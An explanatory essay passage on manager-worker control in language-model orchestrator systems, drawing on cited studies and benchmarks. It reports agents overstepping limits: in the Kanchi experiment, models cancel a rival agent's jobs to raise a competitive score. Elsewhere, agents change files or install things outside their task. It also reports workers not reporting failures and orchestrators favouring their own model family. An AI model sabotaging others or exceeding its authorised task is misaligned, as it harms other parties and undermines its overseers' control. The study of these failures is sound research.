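A worker that resists its manager isn't necessarily like a person with weak self-control. The gallery bonus is worth 6 to the worker whether the gallery is one step away or a hundred, so it would choose the gallery even if it had to settle its route a day in advance. It doesn't make a plan and then abandon it when the moment comes. The manager is like the bank owner whose employee makes loans to friends and would approve them just as readily a month ahead.

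The case changes if the pull of the bonus weakens with distance. Suppose the pull is 6 at the gallery entrance and shrinks by a tenth with each step away from it. The gallery takes four extra steps, so the worker chooses it only when the pull is above 4. The pull is about 4.4 three steps from the entrance and about 3.9 four steps away. The worker alone can therefore produce a true reversal. A robot that settles its route four or more steps back will choose the hall, then turn into the gallery if it can choose again at the entrance.

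Animals sometimes behave this way. Dayan and colleagues describe Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs with food on the far side of a bent fence. Dogs that started far enough from the food ran round the fence and ate it, but those that started close to the fence ran straight at the food and never reached it. Their built-in response looks myopic because it is directed at whatever is within reach, even if the animal isn't discounting the future more heavily at that moment. Dayan and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen when a cream bun draws a person into a bakery on the way to work. They don't think this explains all steep discounting, since people also show it in tasks where there is nothing to approach.

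A short-sighted drive could also come from learning. Peysakhovich suggests that a system that learns only from its own experience will soon learn that donuts are delicious, but it won't connect them with a failed diet, because that harm comes much later. A system that plans with a model of the world can take the harm into account. The two would then pursue different rewards even though nobody had given them different ones. He offers this as a plausible origin for the doer's tastes but doesn't simulate the learning.

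A worker's drive can be far-sighted. The animal that learned to value water could plan a long trip to reach it, and the light in the maze could attract the agent from the far side. A far-sighted drive makes commitment harder to arrange. If the pull of the gallery fades with distance, the worker has almost no reason to object when the manager orders it to lock the gallery the evening before. But if the bonus is worth as much in the evening as at the entrance, the worker already has a reason to leave the gallery open, and the manager has to overcome that preference to get the door locked.

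## Language models as workers

The manager of a frozen robot can choose which orders to give but can't change how the robot responds to them. Many systems built from language models work in much the same way. A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then train it further to answer questions and use tools such as web search. In an orchestrator system, one language model, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and writes instructions for its workers, which are other language models usually called subagents.

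According to *SwarmBench* (2026), an orchestrator that creates a worker during a task specifies the worker's role, underlying model, tools and starting text. The orchestrator doesn't specify a reward. The worker's training ended before it received its instructions, so if that training left it with lasting tendencies, it has a baseline that the orchestrator didn't choose.

### Orders in words

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of Claude models. An orchestrator makes a plan, saves it, and creates several workers that search the web at the same time for different parts of the answer. Each worker sends back a report, and the orchestrator decides whether to order more research or write the final answer. One test asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found them, while a single model searching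 for one thing after another did not.

On Anthropic's internal tests, the team did 90.2 percent better than the single model, but it also used much more text. Such teams typically process about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic thinks they work mainly because they process enough text to solve the problem. The gain is therefore weak evidence that dividing the work helps in itself.

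The system keeps information hiding, one of Dayan and Hinton's two principles. Each worker has only its order and the results of its own searches, and the orchestrator receives the worker's report without the searches behind it. The other principle, reward hiding, doesn't apply because no agent receives a reward while the system is answering a question. Anthropic's engineers changed the system's behaviour mostly by rewriting the instructions.

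In Anthropic's later agent teams, one session still assigns the tasks, but the workers can also write to one another. Developers may train such systems as well as instruct them. Zhang (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that the public material on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex doesn't show whether the companies train their models to coordinate.

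### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the company Moonshot, describes an orchestrator that does learn by reinforcement. Its workers are saved earlier versions of the model, and they stay frozen. The orchestrator's reward is

task result + λ₁ × (bonus for creating workers) + λ₂ × (bonus for workers that finish).

The first bonus encourages delegation, because an orchestrator in training may settle into doing everything itself and never learn what delegation could achieve. With only that bonus, however, it could earn reward by creating many workers with nothing useful to do, so the second bonus rewards subtasks that workers complete. The weights on both bonuses shrink to zero during training. The second bonus resembles the small share of the worker's reward that Kreidieh and colleagues gave their manager, except that Kimi's workers receive no reward.

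Moonshot's researchers froze the workers because it is hard to tell which ones contributed to a team's success or failure. A team can reach the right answer even if one worker makes a mistake, or the wrong answer even if most workers do well. In searches that cover many items, the resulting team was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and scored 79.0 percent on a measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with the single agent's 72.8 percent. Kimi's announcement gives a maximum of 100 workers and 1,500 steps, and Zhang reports 300 workers and 4,000 steps for the next version.

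This orchestrator learns to treat its workers' reports as facts about its surroundings. Like the manager in Hwang and colleagues' maze, it could learn to plan without a source that its workers avoided, whether they were unable or unwilling to use it.

### Steering a model from inside

An upper level can also act directly on the worker's internal state. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tried this with models that learned to predict what comes next, as language models do, but from recorded movements instead of text. The recordings showed expert agents visiting coloured places in a certain order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot, but didn't include the agents' goals.

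A model of this kind processes its input in layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the model and changed the list about halfway through the layers. A controller replaces the list e with e + Ue, where U is a table of numbers. One table makes the model head for the blue place and another for the red one. A second network learned to produce these tables and to switch between them at the right moments. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to choose which table to apply, giving a reward only for completing a longer sequence in an order the model had never seen.

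Without steering, the frozen model mostly repeated familiar sequences and had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a new one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on its movements made no progress in a million attempts, but steering the model internally reached a high success rate. The model passed the reassignment test because it had a default behavior and departed from it when the controller changed the goal.

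This is closer to the planner's use of guilt than a written instruction is, because the controller changes the state from which the worker acts. Guilt also takes away enjoyment, and the nearest equivalent to that loss would be a robot walking worse when the controller sent it to places in an unfamiliar sequence.

Freezing the model was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the model and the controller together from the start, the controller usually switched only once, at the beginning, and later reinforcement learning hardly ever succeeded.

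### Training both levels together

Other researchers have trained language models in both roles. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one small model as both orchestrator and worker, with separate instructions and text for each role. The orchestrator and workers all receive the same learning signal, based on whether the final answer was right. On a test of wide searches, training raised the team's score from 31.2 to 40.0 percent. In *HiPER* (2026), a single model performs both roles within each step. It writes its decision on whether to change the subgoal, then the subgoal, then the action.

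Giving every agent the same signal brings back the problem of assigning credit. Suppose a team tries a question four times and gets it right twice. Every agent receives a signal of about +1 for each successful attempt and about −1 for each failed one. If a worker in a failed attempt found the right answer but the orchestrator didn't use it, training still makes that worker less likely to repeat its good search.

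Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, correct for this with a separate model that is given the right answer and labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. Workers never receive a negative signal for a helpful report or a positive signal for a harmful one. The ignored worker gets 0 instead of −1. They compared four versions of their system on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

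| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Then the orchestrator alone | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Then both, with a shared signal | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Then both, with judged reports | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

The shared signal made reports worse, as Moonshot's researchers would have expected. But training the orchestrator alone didn't help either, and training both levels worked best. The differences in correct answers are only a few points on one test, so the shorter path is the more impressive result. Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest that better reports leave the orchestrator with less to check, though they didn't measure this directly.

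The judge looks at whether a report helps answer the original question, so completing the assignment isn't enough. Suppose the orchestrator orders a worker to investigate the wrong person, and the worker reports good evidence about the right one. A feudal manager would give the worker no reward, but this judge could rate the report as helpful. The worker can therefore gain by disobeying a bad order, as a worker in FeUdal Networks can.

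*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes an arrangement that reverses Kimi's by freezing the main model and training the worker. A search worker might receive a reward of 1 if the main model answers correctly using the documents the worker found, and 0 otherwise. Again, the main model doesn't set the reward. When workers learn in these systems, their reward comes from the task, and they keep what they learned after training ends.

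### When the order is at fault

Many failures in orchestrator systems begin with the instructions given to the workers. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the orchestrator gave orders as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. All three had followed the order, so the fault lay in the goal the orchestrator had set. Anthropic responded by having the orchestrator state an objective, a format for the report, suitable tools and sources, and the limits of the task.

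In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured how much goes wrong between the two levels. They asked four language models for simple facts, such as the release years of five books. Some of the facts were older than the models' training text and some were newer. In one arrangement the model searched the web itself, and in another it could only send orders to workers, which were copies of the same model with web access.

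For the older facts, both arrangements were right 77 percent of the time on average. For the newer ones, the model that searched for itself was right 75 percent of the time, and the orchestrator was right 66 percent of the time. In the worst case, GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth figures fell from 89 to 35 percent when it had to delegate.

The orchestrator sometimes introduced mistakes into its orders. Asked when the book *The Calamity Club* came out, one orchestrator assumed it was a film and told its worker to find the film's release year, so a perfectly obedient worker would search for the wrong thing. In other cases, the worker couldn't open a web page and didn't report the failure, so the orchestrator kept sending it back to the same page. Instructing workers to report such failures helped only a little.

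The orchestrator sometimes overruled a worker that was right. One worker correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* appeared in 2016, but the orchestrator had 2022 stored as the date and rejected the worker's answer. Like the overtrained rat's error, this one persists despite evidence against it, but there is no reason to think it comes from a desire for the later date to be true.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models build AI agents, separates three kinds of failure: the orchestrator never obtained a necessary detail, the orchestrator had the detail but didn't pass it on, or the worker received the detail and still got it wrong. The second kind affected 29 of 292 builds. In the group of tasks on checking compliance with rules, builds with this failure scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

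A rival preference could explain failures only among workers that had the detail. Even some of those workers received it after they had written the code. Counting every unmet order as disobedience would therefore greatly exaggerate how often workers resist.

Developers can also do without the worker, an option the planner doesn't have with the doer. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises developers on when to use fewer subagents and how to move the work into the main model.

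### A taste for the top result

Some tendencies do seem to come from the workers. People testing Anthropic's system noticed that the early agents consistently chose content farms, which are sites full of low-quality text written to rank highly in search engines. They passed over more authoritative academic papers and personal blogs that appeared lower in the results. Carelessness alone would not explain why the agents kept erring in the same direction.

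The agents may have preferred content farms, or they may have opened whatever came first, and content farms came first. Changing the order of the results would show which explanation is right. If an academic paper came first, an agent that preferred content farms would scroll down to find them, as the animal that learned to value water found a new pool, while an agent with a habit of opening the top result would open the paper. Anthropic's account fits either explanation, though the habit is simpler.

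The tendency gave way fairly easily. Anthropic's engineers added advice about the quality of sources to the instructions, and this helped to resolve the problem. By the reassignment test, then, the behaviour largely followed the order once the order mentioned sources. (Anthropic gives no figures, so some of the tendency may have remained.)

It is harder to say whether the added advice was a control cost. If the agents could not have known that the user cared about good sources, the advice gave them missing information, much as adding "in 2025" would have improved the order about semiconductors. If they would have picked the academic paper when asked which source was better, but still opened the content farm when searching, the advice had to overcome a tendency to act against their own judgment. Even then, the control cost was only a few sentences in each order.

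A commitment device, such as a search tool that blocked content farms, would have improved the early agents' reports, but it would have made much less difference once the instructions changed. The agents' use of content farms therefore looks more like a weak default than a drive. If they opened the top result by default, they were short-sighted in the same way as Köhler's dogs, because they favoured whatever was nearest.

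The people testing the system noticed the problem, but the orchestrator apparently did not. The orchestrator and workers were all Claude models. Kimi K2.5, Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, and Wu, Liu and colleagues' system also use copies or versions of the same model at both levels, so a tendency in the worker will often be present in the orchestrator too. If both favor the top result, the orchestrator has no reason to overrule a worker that opens it, and the conflict is between the whole system and the people who built it.

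Fudenberg and Levine's planner and doer also have the same tastes but different horizons. An orchestrator has the whole task in view, while a worker has only its own part. The worker might therefore stop at the first plausible answer, because its job ends with the report. A fuller order would correct this, as it would for the robot that left by the near door. Stopping early would count as a drive only if it continued after the worker received the fuller order.

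### Interfering with another agent's work

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) studies agents that have a reason to go beyond their assignments. Two copies of a language model each prepare a software release before a deadline, using the same limited pool of machines. Written instructions state which release belongs to which agent, but the software lets either agent cancel the other's jobs, which ruins that agent's release. There is no orchestrator, so the written assignment takes the place of its order.

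Kanchi changed how the instructions defined success. In one version, an agent's score, from 0 to 100, depended only on its own release. In the other it was

50 + (own result − other agent's result) / 2.

Suppose one agent will fail and score 0, while the other will succeed and score 100. Under the competitive formula, the failing agent ends with 0, or with 50 if it ruins the other's release. Under the independent formula, it gains nothing by interfering.

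Kanchi also varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included cancelling the other's job, and whether the list gave the consequences. When the list left the action out, no agent interfered in any condition, although agents always had the tool to do so. The table shows the number of runs out of 52 in which an agent interfered when the action was on the list.

| Score | Consequences given | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
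|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Compared with the other agent | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Compared with the other agent | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The list probably drew the agents' attention to a way of raising the score that they would otherwise have missed. Removing the action from the list looks like removing cake from a menu, but if the action were tempting in itself, some agents should have taken it when it was listed and gained them nothing. None took it until the list also gave its consequences.

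Changing the score is also a reassignment test, and the agents' behaviour mostly changed with the score. Under the instructions, each agent was to look after its own release but would earn 50 points for ruining the other agent's. The goal was set wrongly, and the simplest fix is to stop rewarding each agent for the other's failure.

The exceptions are Claude Sonnet 4.5, which interfered three times, and DeepSeek V3.2, which interfered six times, when their scores depended only on their own results. They may have taken the description of the consequences as a hint about what to do. Training might also have left them with some drive to beat a competitor. Nine runs are too few to tell, but repeating the experiment with different wordings would help, because a drive to compete should persist across wordings more than a misread hint would.

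Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, had the same opportunity to raise their expected score by interfering, but didn't take it in any of 100 runs. The older models had interfered in about nine runs out of ten. The newer models' explanations mostly mentioned harm to the other agent, with less emphasis on whose job it was.

The newer models declined to interfere even though the competitive score favoured it, so something other than the score was guiding their choice. This is the experiment's strongest sign of a baseline, and probably one a developer would want. The models may have been following the written assignment, which was also an order. Or they may have acquired an aversion to causing harm in training, as their explanations suggest, though a model's explanation may not describe what caused its choice.

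The experiment could distinguish between the two if it were changed so that restarting the other agent's job would rescue it. A model that kept strictly to its assignment would leave the job alone, but one that cared about harm would be more willing to restart it. If the models do have an aversion to harm, it doesn't look short-sighted, because the other agent's loss comes at the deadline, which may be several rounds after the interference.

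Users also find that agents go beyond their tasks when no competitor is involved. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a classification of failures in delegated work, includes agents that take on extra work, change files or install things outside the agreed task. It classes these as errors in reasoning about what the agent is authorised to do. Suppose a worker repairs the file it was asked to repair and then tidies three others. If it tidies them again after being explicitly told to leave them alone, a misunderstanding is less likely, and it is reasonable to suspect a learned drive to leave everything finished.

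### Tendencies in the orchestrator

In the planner–doer model, the unwanted preference is always in the doer. But a language model that gives orders is also trained, and may have tendencies of its own. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) reports that orchestrators favour workers from their own model family. In two mixed-family groups, the worker from the orchestrator's family received a share 21.4 and 19.7 percentage points above an even split.

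The orchestrator might favour related models for their own sake, or it might choose them because it expects them to be more reliable. If it expects them to be more reliable, a record of their past mistakes should change its choices. If it kept choosing them after seeing that another worker was better, the case for a drive would be stronger. In both cases, the choice would not depend on what any worker wants, and the user would be the one with reason to restrict the orchestrator's options.

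Some orchestrator failures may just reflect gaps in training. Anthropic's early agents kept searching after they had enough results, and some created 50 workers for a simple question. Zhang found no published method, as of May 2026, that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop. An orchestrator without this training can search for too long without any desire to search. Anthropic responded by adding rules to the instructions, such as using one worker and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact.

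### Workers that belong to someone else

So far, one developer has controlled both the manager and the workers and could in principle retrain either, but that may become less common. According to Zhang, the version of Kimi that followed K2.5 included an early preview of groups that combine agents from different companies. Ivanov and colleagues study payments because they expect many future AI agents to have separate hosts with their own interests.

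Suppose an orchestrator asks an airline's agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. If the airline has trained the agent to sell its own seats, the agent may offer the airline's cheapest flight and leave out a rival's cheaper one. It will do the same for Rome, so it fails the reassignment test. The orchestrator can't retrain the agent, but a search tool that compared all the airlines would be worth having on every trip.

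Paying this agent is harder than paying the learning agent in Ivanov and colleagues' model. They train their principal with access to the agent's learned values, then test it against an agent whose values it can't inspect. Unlike their agent, a frozen language model doesn't learn from payments, and promising it one only adds text to its instructions. The orchestrator's owner would have to pay the airline to change the agent, so the dispute is much like the one between the bank owner and the employee who lends to friends. The airline might plan years ahead, so the agent's bias needn't be short-sighted.
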